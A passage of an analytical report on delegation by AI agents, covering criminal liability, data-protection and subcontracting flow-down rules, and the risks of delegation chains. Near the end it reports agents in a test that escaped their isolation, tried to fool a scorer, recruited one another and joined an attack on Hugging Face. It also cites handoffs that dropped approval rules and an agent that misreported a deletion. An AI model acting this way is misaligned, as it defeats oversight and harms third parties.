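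Suppose the envelope contains stolen documents instead of badges, and the courier does not know. Under the English criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, when a person carries out the physical act of a crime without knowing the facts that make it criminal, the law treats whoever planned the act as the offender. In an old case that Krook describes, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child and did not convict his wife.

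The doctrine works well when a human user planned the crime and an AI agent only hired the courier, because responsibility passes up to the user. It fails if the agent made the plan, because responsibility then passes to a program, which has no legal personality and no guilty mind, and the user may have wanted nothing illegal.

Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, its developer and the person the agent hired would each be criminally liable in five scenarios. His conclusions are as follows.

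| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns to crime while pursuing a lawful goal | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| A user deliberately has the agent commit a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users prompt the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
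| Agents recruit further agents and people | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

In the first scenario, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people through Fiverr to found the company and run the meetings. Krook finds clear liability in one of the 20 combinations and none in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence. He concludes that criminal law has a serious gap.

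The totals make the gap look larger than it is. His individual verdicts are one yes, eight that depend on a mental state, three "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and eight no, so he seems to have counted two of the unlikely ones as conditional in his totals. Five of the eight noes are for the AI agent itself, which could not be liable in any scenario. Without it, only three of the remaining 15 combinations are firm noes: the user and the developer in the first scenario, and the user whom nobody can identify. The last is mainly a problem of detection, as with any anonymous crime.

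A combination without liability leaves nobody responsible for the crime only if every other party in the same row also escapes liability. That can't happen when a known user deliberately orders the crime, but it can when the user's goal was lawful, the agent went wrong, the developer wasn't negligent and the people the agent hired knew nothing. This narrower gap matches the case of an agent exceeding what its user authorised.

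Critics could reply that even this gap exists only in criminal law. The victim may still have a civil claim, and AB 316 removes one defence to it in California. Krook doubts that a negligence claim would often succeed, because the harm must have been foreseeable and agents act in ways their users don't predict. He accepts that this will change as the risks become common knowledge. The law also works as intended when the courier with the stolen documents goes free, because innocent agency is meant to protect people like him.

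Much of the analysis is specific to English law. The rules on accessories come from a British statute of 1861 and later English cases, including one that requires a helper to know the "essential matters" of the offence. Other countries have their own versions of innocent agency, and the count of 20 might differ there. Krook also relies on a rule from *Chan Wing-siu* (1985) that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). Under the old rule, a user who merely foresaw a further crime as possible could be liable for it. *Jogee* treats foresight only as evidence of intent, which makes it harder to convict a user whose agent commits a worse crime than the user had in mind.

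Krook's proposed remedies include holding users and hired people liable without proof of fault (strict liability) where the risks are common knowledge. He would also create offences for knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards, and hold developers strictly liable if their systems endanger society at large. He rejects punishing the AI itself because anyone could start a new copy.

Strict liability for hired people is the weakest of these ideas. It could punish a courier who asked what was in the envelope and got a convincing lie, even though he has the least information and probably the least money of anyone involved. Krook's other suggestion for hired people, a duty to take reasonable care, is fairer. Under that duty, someone who accepted a huge bank transfer from an unknown agent without asking why would be liable. A sensible courier would keep his messages because, as Krook warns, when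 the user is anonymous the hired person may be the only human the police can identify, which gives them a strong reason to blame him.

### What the hired person is owed

Under innocent agency, the less a courier knows about a job, the safer he is from prosecution and the more useful he is to a criminal. But Krook notes that wilful ignorance may count as knowledge, so the courier can't rely on refusing to ask. He needs enough information to recognise an illegal job and turn it down.

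For the badges, "name badges for a business meeting" would be enough, and it reveals nothing about the guests. The purpose matters more when an agent has divided a plan into pieces. JURIST's contributor describes how an agent could track somebody's movements by paying several strangers to each note one harmless-looking fact. Simple screening rules like those Mehta and Deshkumar tried would probably miss such a plan if a platform checked each listing separately. The platform would have to compare an account's listings with one another, but an agent could spread them over several accounts.

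The courier should also know that software is directing him, and for whom. European law partly provides for this. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* lists workers' rights under the Directive to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions about working conditions. The Directive also bans platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. A platform that used a language model to bargain over fees by chat would find it hard to comply, because the model could easily infer from a worker's messages that he is desperate and offer him less. But these duties apply to platforms and may not cover a customer's own agent.

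If an agent judges the work, it can misread a photograph and withhold the fee from a courier who did everything right. KlawWorker, a small platform for agents, lets a worker ask its staff to review a rejection, and they may release the money, return it or split it. Their decision is final, which requires a lot of trust in the platform, but at least a person looks at the evidence.

Safety gets less attention. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* found no mention of insurance or worker protection on RentAHuman's site shortly after its launch. This matters because delivery work is dangerous. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a Dresden study in which German delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. An agent may not detect that a street is icy, so the courier should be able to stop and still be paid for the part he has done. Somebody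 should also decide beforehand who pays if he falls.

Most of this would fit in the booking message. The meeting agent could write that it is an AI system acting for a named user, that the envelope holds name badges for a meeting, and that the fee is $15 on delivery, with half payable if the courier has to turn back. The message could end with the phone number of a person who will answer questions and complaints. That person is normally the user, so the agent would have to tell the user about the hire before sending the message.

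## How do subcontracting rules pass duties down, and could they bind subagents?

A courier's booking message binds only the person who accepts it, so if he passes the envelope to a cousin, the cousin isn't bound. Businesses handle this problem with flow-down clauses, which oblige a contractor to impose the same duty on its subcontractors. Legislators often require these clauses when a subcontractor who isn't bound by the duty could harm someone who signed none of the contracts, such as a guest whose allergy details end up on a stranger's laptop.

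European data-protection law, the EU's rules for financial firms and US government procurement rules all rely on flow-downs, which pass a contractor's duties on to its subcontractors. Their drafters had companies in mind, so the rules need some adapting to apply to software subagents.

### Personal data in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a business uses another company's AI agent to organise the meeting, the business is the controller of the guests' data and the other company is probably its processor. If the processor brings in a further company to handle the data, lawyers call that company a sub-processor.

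Article 28 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) forbids a processor from engaging another processor without the controller's "prior specific or general written authorisation". A specific authorisation covers a particular company and job. A general one lets the processor choose other processors itself, but it must tell the controller about any addition or replacement so that the controller can object.

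The processor must also bind the sub-processor to the data-protection duties in the processor's own contract with the controller. *Controller and processor*, the United Kingdom's nearly identical version of the article, requires that contract to make the processor follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data confidential, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If the sub-processor fails to meet its duties, the first processor remains "fully liable" to the controller. The textile company in *Calico* had no such protection, because it had no contract with the foreign bank and Barclays' terms excluded liability.

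A data controller must know every company in a long processing chain, not only the first tier, according to *Opinion 22/2024* (2024). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issued the opinion after the Danish regulator raised the question in July 2024. The controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor, however low the risk. It needs these details partly because people can ask who has received their data, and partly because a company in the middle of the chain may go bankrupt or stop answering.

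The EDPB also says that if a processor requests a specific authorisation and gets no answer in the time allowed, it should treat the request as refused. Under a general authorisation, the controller has to object if it wants to stop a change, so the processor must actively point out the change and allow enough time to object. The controller should also give the processor criteria for choosing sub-processors. The controller still makes the final decision on each one, even when it relies on information from the processor.

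### Banks and their suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 EU regulation, is meant to keep financial firms running when their computer systems or suppliers fail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) adds detailed rules on subcontracting, which entered into force on 22 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ* (2025). The rules cover only technology services that support a firm's "critical or important functions". That might include an agent that processes a bank's payments, but probably not one that books its staff retreat.

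Before signing, the bank must decide whether the supplier may subcontract such a service, and the contract must state which services are eligible and on what conditions. If the supplier subcontracts a service that the contract did not explicitly permit, the bank may end the contract. Silence is therefore treated as a refusal, as it was when the FCC wanted to hand decisions to state regulators. The rules also count companies in the same corporate group as subcontractors, so a supplier needs the same permission to pass work to a sister company.

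Once the bank has permitted subcontracting, the supplier must announce any material change early enough for the bank to assess the risk, and the contract must set a "reasonable notice period". The supplier may make the change if the bank approves it or does not object before the period ends. If the supplier makes the change before the period ends without approval, or despite an objection, the bank may end the contract.

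The bank must also have enough expertise, staff and money of its own to monitor the subcontracted service. Few people who use a meeting agent could meet a similar requirement, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on their consent. The bank must also consider how far the service depends on one subcontractor or a few. One outage could stop all 200 of a product's subagents if they all run on one company's model.

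### US government contracts

A federal contractor may need the government's consent to subcontract, depending partly on whether the government has approved its purchasing system. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.244-2 Subcontracts* (2020), a standard clause in many federal contracts, a contractor without an approved system needs written consent for subcontracts that reimburse costs or pay for labour by the hour, and for fixed-price subcontracts above certain amounts. Its request must describe the work and give the subcontractor's name and price, among other things. A contractor with an approved system needs consent only for subcontracts that the contracting officer has listed.

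The Department of Energy's *Part 44* (2026) lets officials approve a contractor's purchasing system only after finding that it is efficient and adequately protects the government's interests. They can withdraw the approval at any time. The contractor thus gets standing permission based on an inspection of how it chooses subcontractors. An employer could similarly test how a meeting agent picks subagents and outside agents before letting it choose them on its own. A single user planning one meeting could not run such tests, but might rely on an independent auditor.

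One of the thresholds is 5% of the contract's estimated cost. Suppose the meeting agent had to ask before paying any helper more than 5% of a $20,000 budget, or $1,000. It would have to ask about the $6,000 hotel booking but not about the $15 courier, which seems right. But a helper's fee is a poor measure of how much damage the helper can do, since the agent could also hire a freelancer for a fixed $200 to negotiate a $4,000 venue booking without asking.

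The same clause bans subcontracts that pay costs plus a percentage of those costs, because the subcontractor would earn more by spending more. An operator that charges a 20% markup on its subagents' usage has the same incentive. A user who agrees to subagents under such pricing should at least set a spending cap.

Another standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.244-6 Subcontracts for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), lists the flow-downs that contractors must put into these subcontracts. The October 2025 version has 24 numbered items, many of which apply only under certain conditions. Their subjects range from protecting information systems to combating human trafficking. A contractor must also pass on the clause itself, so each subcontractor must impose the list on its own subcontractors.

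The government has been rewriting its procurement rules, but the Department of Energy's April 2026 text keeps the consent clause in its June 2020 form and reorganises the rules around it. The new text also bars officials from requiring a contractor to impose any unlisted clause on its suppliers of commercial products and services.

### The common parts

| | GDPR | EU financial rules | US procurement |
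|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Written, either for a particular sub-processor or in general | The contract must permit subcontracting of the service | Written, for certain subcontracts |
| Equivalent duties | The same data-protection duties in substance | Matching duties on security, continuity and access | A list of clauses, some conditional |
| Record of the chain | The identity of every processor | The supplier must be able to identify all relevant subcontractors | Details of each subcontract that needs consent |
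| Audit | The controller may inspect, and processors pass this duty down | The bank and its regulators may inspect subcontractors | The government may review the contractor's purchasing system |
| Ending the arrangement | The processor deletes or returns the data | The bank may end the contract if the supplier breaks the subcontracting rules | Officials may withdraw approval of the purchasing system |
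| Liability | The first processor remains liable to the controller | The supplier is responsible for its subcontractors' services | Consent does not normally relieve the contractor of responsibility |

The last row matters most to anyone deciding whether to consent. When the Australian maize importers let a firm take over their committee's work, the committee's liability ended. Under these rules, by contrast, a customer can agree to a subcontractor without releasing the first contractor. The customer also keeps its own duties. A bank still answers to its regulators, and a business that organises a meeting must still answer its guests' questions about their data.

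### What replaces a subagent's signature

A flow-down clause binds the company that operates a subagent but not the subagent itself, because a subagent can't make a contract or be sued. The company has to turn each promise into an instruction in the subagent's task or a limit on its access.

A technical limit is usually better than an instruction where one is available. A subagent without access to the mailbox can't email the guests from it, whereas a freelancer who promises not to write to them may still have their addresses. Some duties are too vague for a technical limit. For example, "Use the dietary notes only to plan the meals" has to be an instruction, and the subagent may misread it. The operator can reduce the harm by removing the guests' names from the notes before sharing them.

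Consent also works differently for subagents, because a user can't sensibly authorise one that doesn't exist yet. The user can instead give standing permission within limits, and the operator can check each new subagent against those limits. For outside agents and people, the authorisation should name the company or person where possible.

The operator's record should contain each subagent's task, the data it received, the model it ran on and the company that hosted the model. If a guest asks who has seen her allergy information, the EDPB expects the controller to give her the recipients' names, so most of the record would be of no use to her. But the operator would need the other details to trace how the information leaked if it did.

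Subagents are easier to audit than subcontractors because the operator can store every instruction and result, though the user still needs a contract with the operator to have a right to see those records. Ending the arrangement is also easier, since the operator can stop a subagent and cut off its access at once. But the operator should delete the files and stored conversation directly rather than rely on the subagent's report that it has done so. One of the agents that Cheong and colleagues discuss reported deleting names that remained in its working context.

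Liability is the easiest part of subcontracting rules to apply to AI agents because it stays with the operator rather than passing to the subagent. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible tasks, and one such firebreak could be to make the first company answer for everything done below it in the chain. This helps less if the user runs the agent on their own computer, because the user is then the operator and may have nobody else to hold responsible, except perhaps the company that supplied the model.

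### Terms for three helpers

Suppose a business asks a company to organise a meeting, and the company's agent needs help with the catering numbers, the hotel rooms and the price of the venue. The agent uses a copy of itself, a hotel group's booking agent and a freelancer.

The copy gets an instruction:

> Count the meals of each kind requested in the dietary replies. The file contains no names. Use it only for this task. Do not contact anybody, search the web or start another subagent. Return only the totals and any unclear replies, unchanged and with their row numbers.

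The company supports this by giving the copy access to only that file, with no mailbox, payment card, web access or tool for starting subagents. It stops the copy after ten minutes and deletes its working files. It keeps the instruction and the result for the business to inspect, and remains responsible if the count is wrong.

The hotel group can accept binding terms, although its booking agent can't:

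> The hotel group will book up to 20 rooms for no more than $6,000 in total and is responsible for what its booking agent does. The group will use the guests' names and dates only for this booking and will not give them to another company without our client's written approval. No answer within two days means no. Any company it uses must accept the same limits. On request, it will name every company that received the data and show how it checked them. It will delete the data after the stay, except where the law requires it to keep records. If it breaks these terms, our client may cancel the remaining rooms without charge.

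A hotel group would probably not negotiate these terms for 20 rooms. It would offer its standard ones, and the meeting agent would have to compare them with those above. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the economic theory that firms do some work internally because negotiating with outsiders and monitoring them costs money. A small customer can seldom afford much negotiation or monitoring. If the group's terms let it share the data freely, the agent could ask the business whether to accept them. It could also look for a hotel that will hold the rooms under the company's name until the guests arrive.

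The freelancer gets a contract that she can read and decline:

> You will bargain with the venue for our client, who has approved your engagement. You may offer up to $4,000 for the two days, but only our client can accept a deal. Keep the limit confidential, even after the job ends. Do the work yourself. Ask us before you involve another person or put our information into an AI system, and make sure that person or system is under the same limits. Send us a note of each offer. The fee is $200. We may end the job at any time and will pay for the work you have done. Call the person named below with any questions.

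The term about AI systems is there because a human contractor can also re-delegate. A freelancer who pastes her instructions into a chatbot to draft an email has given the client's top price to the company that runs the chatbot, perhaps without thinking of this as sharing.

Even with these contracts, the business may be able to sue the hotel group or the freelancer only if the company contracted in the business's name. If the company contracted for itself, the business may have a claim only against the company. The company's contract with the business should therefore make the company responsible for everyone it brings in.

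### When does a subagent add a sub-processor?

Article 28 of the GDPR doesn't mention AI subagents. The EDPB reads it as applying when a processor intends to engage "another player" for work that requires handling personal data. The GDPR defines a processor as a person, company, public authority or other body. A program is none of these, so a subagent can't be a sub-processor, but the company that runs it can.

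If the company starts 200 copies on its own servers, it has not brought in another company, so it needs no new authorisation under Article 28(2). It must still follow the controller's instructions and protect the data in every copy. If it sends the dietary notes to a cheaper model that another company hosts, that company probably becomes a sub-processor, even if a single subagent uses the model for only three seconds.

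The rules are harder to apply when the business has already approved the host. A specific authorisation covers a particular job, so permission to draft invitations on the host's servers would not clearly cover sorting allergies there. Under a general authorisation, the host may already be on the approved list, and a second subagent would not add anyone to it. The host's sister company is a separate legal body, so it would probably count as a new sub-processor.

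Article 28(2) may also not cover an outside agent's operator. The EDPB says the parties must work out their roles from the facts. A hotel group that uses guests' names to run its own hotels may be a controller in its own right, not a sub-processor. The business would then need a legal basis for sharing the names with the group, and the rule about authorising sub-processors would not apply. That rule would apply if the group only provided a booking service on the business's behalf.

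Article 28 therefore depends on whether the recipient handles personal data, while the test for re-delegation depends on whether the recipient has anything to decide. A website that converts the guest list into another file format decides nothing, but the company that runs it receives 40 names and may need authorisation as a sub-processor. An outside agent that compares venues has a lot to decide, but if it receives only the dates and the headcount, it handles no personal data and Article 28 doesn't apply. A product that asked for consent only when the GDPR required it would not ask about the venue agent, and one that asked only about subagents would not ask about the file converter.

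### Weeks of notice for seconds of work

Neither the EDPB's opinion nor the financial rules set a number of days for objecting to a new subcontractor, but contracts often allow several weeks. With 14 days' notice, a subagent with a 40-second task would wait about 30,000 times as long as it worked.

The notice requirement applies to new companies, so an operator can usually start subagents on its own servers without notifying the customer each time. It may start thousands of subagents a day while using the same two or three hosting companies all year. It can list those hosts when the customer signs up and announce any new one in advance.

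The conflict arises when an agent looks for help while it is working. If the hotel is full, the meeting agent might find a booking agent it has never used and need to send it the guest list within a minute. The company could get several booking services approved beforehand, but the best offer may come from one that wasn't approved.

The business could give a general authorisation with criteria, approving any booking service that holds a security certificate and keeps its data in the EU. It would still have the right to object, so it must learn who each new company is and have time to refuse it. This makes Article 28 hard to reconcile with an open market in which agents pick one another within seconds. The agent can ask for prices without naming any guests, then wait for approval before it sends the guest list.

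Shorter notice might suit some changes. An hour is enough if somebody at the business is watching for the message, but a request sent at two in the morning would expire unread. The rule for specific authorisations is safer because an unanswered request counts as a refusal. The financial rules let the change go ahead when nobody replies, which is reasonable for a bank with staff who review such notices but not for a business where nobody is awake to read them.

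### Checking the lower tiers

Flow-downs can produce a complete set of signed contracts that nobody has checked. The EDPB suggests that a controller check a sample of the contracts in the chain, with closer checks where the risk is high, as it might be for the guests' allergies. It does not require the controller to read every contract. If two of 40 subcontracts lack a duty to delete the data, a controller who reads five at random has only about a 24% chance of finding at least one of the two.

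The EDPB points out that contractual clauses can't by themselves prove that a company does what it promised, and the same is true of instructions to subagents. An operator could use ordinary software to check that all 40 instructions contained the ban on contacting guests, but it would have to look at what the subagents did to learn whether they obeyed.

US officials mostly don't deal directly with lower-tier subcontractors. The Department of Energy's text forbids them to consent to a subcontract that would oblige them to do so. Instead, they review how the contractor manages its purchasing. This keeps responsibility clear, but the government then learns about a distant subcontractor mainly through a company that may not want to report bad news. The EU's financial rules go further and give the bank and its regulators a right to inspect subcontractors. According to the same rules, though,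 a bank may struggle to get information from companies it has no direct relationship with.

In the meeting example, the business can check its own subagents fairly well if it can see the records, but it can see almost nothing behind the hotel group's agent unless the group cooperates. The same duty may therefore be well enforced at the first tier but barely enforceable by the third.

### Copying too much

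Flow-down lists also tend to grow. The number of federal clauses that had to go into subcontracts for commercial products and services rose from four in 1995 to 27 in January 2025, according to the Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), a contractors' trade group. The group has an interest in shorter lists, but the clauses are easy to count. The October 2025 list still includes a clause on drones and another on US-flagged ships. Some clauses apply only under certain conditions, so a subcontractor has to look up other clauses to find out which ones apply to it.

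Contractors are tempted to copy every clause into a subcontract because nobody gets into trouble for including an irrelevant one. An operator could likewise give every subagent all of the user's instructions. The subagent sorting meals would then read about train times, speakers' fees and badge colours, and might overlook the one rule about unclear replies. Giving a subagent too little is also risky. Claude Code's research subagents, for example, start without the user's standing instructions. The operator therefore has to decide what each subagent needs, and even then instructions can get lost later in the chain.

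The EDPB reads "the same" duties to mean that a sub-processor's contract must impose the same obligations in substance, but not necessarily in the same words. This reading is useful for subagents, because an instruction copied word for word can reveal the secret it protects, so the wording sometimes ought to change. For example, if the user has told the meeting agent that two guests must not stay in the same hotel because they are getting divorced, the hotel group's agent needs to know only which guests go in which building.

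## How do the risks grow with the length and size of a chain?

Suppose the rule about the two divorcing guests has to pass from the meeting agent down a chain of five subagents, the last of which books the rooms. If the rule has a 0.95 probability of surviving each handoff, and a lost rule never comes back, the probability that it reaches the last subagent is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so it is lost almost a quarter of the time.

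Recursion depth is the number of successive handoffs between the first agent and the last, which is five here. Fan-out is the number of helpers that one agent starts directly, which is one here. A larger fan-out adds a different risk because more agents could do something the user never agreed to.

### How quickly a tree grows

If every agent starts *b* helpers, down to a depth of *d*, there are 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* agents in total. With five helpers each and a depth of three, that is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents, but a user who looked only at the meeting agent's own helpers would count five.

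The table uses a fan-out of five and two invented probabilities: a 95% chance that each handoff preserves an instruction, and a 0.1% chance that each agent, independently of the others, does something unauthorised, such as paying a deposit without permission.

| Depth | Agents in total | Chance that an agent at the bottom has the instruction | Chance of at least one unauthorised act |
|---|---|---|---|
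| 1 | 6 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 31 | 90% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 156 | 86% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 781 | 81% | 54% |
| 5 | 3,906 | 77% | 98% |

The last column is one minus the chance that every agent behaves, which for 156 agents is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶. Claude Code's default limit of three layers would allow a tree of this size, because its limit of 20 subagents applies only to those running at once.

Most agents in such a tree are at the bottom, so they know the user's instruction only at third hand. On average, about 20 of the 155 helpers would lack the rule about the two guests, and the chance that all 155 have it is about 1 in 2,800.

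These totals count every agent, but many agents can do little harm. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) distinguishes branches that only produce drafts from those that get a power with outside effects, such as access to a secret. Each descendant with such a power adds a possible route to irreversible harm. If only six of the 156 agents could spend money or send email, the chance of an unauthorised payment or message would be about 0.6% instead of 14.5%, though the other 150 could still give bad advice.

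Small permissions can also add up. If each of the 156 agents may spend $50 without asking, together they may spend $7,800. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and named "aggregation bounds" and enforcing permissions while agents are running as the two main unresolved gaps.

### When agents decide how many helpers to start

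The number of helpers a real agent starts depends on the task, so one agent may start none and another 12. Mathematicians call this kind of growth a branching process, and they use the same model for infections, where each patient infects a varying number of others.

Suppose each agent starts *m* others on average, with no limit on depth. The first agent then starts *m* helpers on average, those start *m*² between them, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − *m*). That gives 5 agents at *m* = 0.8, 10 at *m* = 0.9 and 100 at *m* = 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. A model update that made agents delegate slightly more often, raising *m* from 0.8 to 0.9, would double the expected number of agents.

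The expected total is also a poor guide to any particular job. Suppose each agent starts two helpers with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise starts none, so that *m* is 0.8. The average job then involves 5 agents, with a standard deviation of about 11, because the first agent works alone in 60% of jobs but a few jobs involve dozens of agents. If the probability of starting two helpers rises to 0.6, *m* becomes 1.2. Two jobs in three still end on their own, but the rest keep growing until an outside limit, such as a spending cap, stops them. A developer who tested the system on two or three jobs could easily miss this unchecked growth.

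The model assumes that *m* stays the same at every level. It should usually fall, because a subtask is smaller than the task it came from and leaves less to hand over. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing what agents keep in memory, requires each handoff to shrink the job. Before a subagent can start another, it must declare which part of its work it is handing over and which part it will keep. The chain must therefore end eventually, and the paper reports no runaway delegation in its evaluation. The chain can still be long, though, if each subagent keeps only a small part of the work. The system in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lets every subagent start its own subagents but limits the depth to three by default.

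Agents have started too many helpers in practice. In 2025 Anthropic described building a research product with a lead agent and parallel subagents. The software developer Willison quoted its statement that early agents made errors "like spawning 50 subagents for simple queries". They also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted one another with updates. Anthropic corrected such behaviour mainly by rewriting the agents' instructions. The 50 subagents were a problem of fan-out, which depth would have multiplied. If each had started 50 more, there would have been 2,551 agents, including the lead.

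### When agents' mistakes are not independent

The 14.5% figure assumes that each agent acts independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as they did in the Hanabi experiment. In the extreme case, where all 156 agents are copies that always act alike, the chance of any unauthorised act would be only 0.1%, but all 156 would commit it. The expected number of unauthorised acts is 0.156 in both cases, but a user might be able to absorb one wrong payment and not 156.

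Survival also isn't independent from one handoff to the next, because some instructions are clear enough to survive almost anything, while others are vague from the start. Suppose half of the instructions always survive a handoff and the other half survive each one with a probability of 0.9. The average for one handoff is still 0.95, but after five handoffs about 80% survive, compared with 77% if every instruction had a 0.95 chance at each handoff. All the losses are among the vague instructions, of which only 59% survive.

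Surapani and colleagues also point out that delegation can merge as well as branch, so an agent may receive the same instruction by two routes. With three independent handoffs on each route, at least one copy arrives 98% of the time, but the agent may receive two conflicting versions.

Dependence between agents is most dangerous when one agent's conduct changes what the others do. If any agent that breaks the rules leads 90% of the others to break them too, the chance of at least one violation in a tree of 156 agents is still about 14.5%, but the expected number of agents involved rises from 0.156 to about 20.

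### Agents that enlisted one another

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

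A mistake in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which pressed agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

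METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% joined in. If each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of joining, the expected number would have been about 0.5. In their recorded reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks but thought it would help the group.

OpenAI had given each agent its own task, and no principal had authorised any of them to assign work to another. The agents didn't need to start subagents, because they enlisted agents that were already running. A branching process that defines *m* as the number of helpers *started* would therefore have missed this growth, as would a limit on depth or fan-out that counted only new subagents.

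The incident is weak evidence about how often ordinary agents would behave like this. The test rewarded breaking into software, many of its tasks were impossible, and one of the models, an internal one, was unusually persistent. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. But the incident shows that agents can build a large chain of delegation that nobody designed.

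A commentary in Social Europe argues that the agents had no goals of their own and only pursued those people had assigned, so responsibility stays with whoever sets the goals and runs the systems. That fits the legal view of software as an instrument. On that view, OpenAI could not blame the coordinator for the enlistment, though this doesn't mean that anyone consented to it. The commentary says around 1,200 agents took part in the attack, which is METR's figure for the message board.

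### How instructions lose their force

The 5% loss per handoff was an assumption. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how a handoff can affect a rule that forbids an action until somebody approves it. In each of 1,296 trials, one model call read the full record and correctly identified such a rule. A second wrote a handoff note, and a third, which saw the note but not the full record, chose what to do.

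When the note carried the rule over directly, the rule always remained binding, and the last model never chose a forbidden action. When the writer condensed the record through several simulated steps, 97.2% of the notes weakened or lost the rule, and the last model chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of trials. When the writer left the missing approval for the next agent to deal with, fewer notes weakened the rule (76.7%), but the last model chose a forbidden action more often, in 60.8% of trials.

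A note could weaken the rule while still mentioning it. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a reviewer found that nobody had approved sending a summary outside the company. The note described the missing approval as a formality, and the last model asked to send the summary. A meeting agent could do the same by rewriting "do not sign until the user approves" as "user approval pending".

These rates are probably higher than everyday use would produce. The tasks were artificial, and Sun and colleagues told the last model to treat the note as authoritative and not to let a mere caveat stop it. The condensing steps also took place within a single response, so the 97.2% can't be converted into a loss per handoff. In a separate comparison, a light summary weakened the rule in 25% of cases but led to no forbidden actions. If each of five successive summaries weakened 25% of the rules still intact,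 only 24% would survive unweakened.

Sun and colleagues also tried two remedies on the same 64 damaged notes. Restoring the full rule, including who could approve the action and what to do in the meantime, reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last model to check for authorisation reduced them to 1.6% but left the note unrepaired. In a longer chain, restoring the rule would help every later agent that reads the note, while the check would help only the agent that makes it.

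*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can build working AI agents, gives a rate of lost details from a less contrived setting. An orchestrator gathered requirements and passed the programming to a subagent, which received only what the orchestrator wrote in each request. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a detail that the program needed but never passed it on. In one case the missing detail was the name under which a contract would arrive, so the finished program never received the contract it was supposed to review. Compliance-checking programs with such a loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The 9.9% is a lower bound, because a detail that the orchestrator passed on too late counted as the subagent's mistake. Assuming a 5% loss per handoff is therefore not obviously pessimistic.

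Orchestrators also add details when they pass on a task. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), models looked up simple facts, such as the years in which books came out. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, an orchestrator running on GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015 for the song, so the user got the wrong year for the novel.

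Information about problems can also get lost as results pass back up the chain. When a website refused access, a single agent could see the refusal and try elsewhere, and it answered 73% of the affected questions correctly. An orchestrator that had to delegate every search answered 54% correctly. It saw only the subagent's final answer, which might not mention the refusal.

### Do more agents do better work?

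Stojanovska and colleagues compared a single agent that could search the web with an orchestrator that had to delegate searches to subagents. They used four models and four sets of questions, each divided into older facts and facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. Compulsory delegation was less accurate than the single agent in 21 of the 32 comparisons, more accurate in 10 and equal in one. An orchestrator that could choose when to delegate was less accurate than the single agent in 22. On recent facts, average accuracy was 75% for the single agent and 66% with compulsory delegation. But the smallest model, Qwen, was more accurate with compulsory delegation in six of its eight comparisons.

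*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of team designs. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and design on six benchmarks, and gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets. In the simplest teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator reviewed the work. Some teams had agents debate as equals, and others combined debate with an orchestrator.

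Separate agents reportedly amplified errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the agents' records. They don't compare failure rates, which differed much less. A single agent failed at 53.4% of the tasks, centralised teams at 53.7%, and separate agents at 63.0%, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate.

These averages combine very different results across tasks. Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and teams whose agents worked separately scored 70.0% lower. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check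 the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting, which was the only necessary step.

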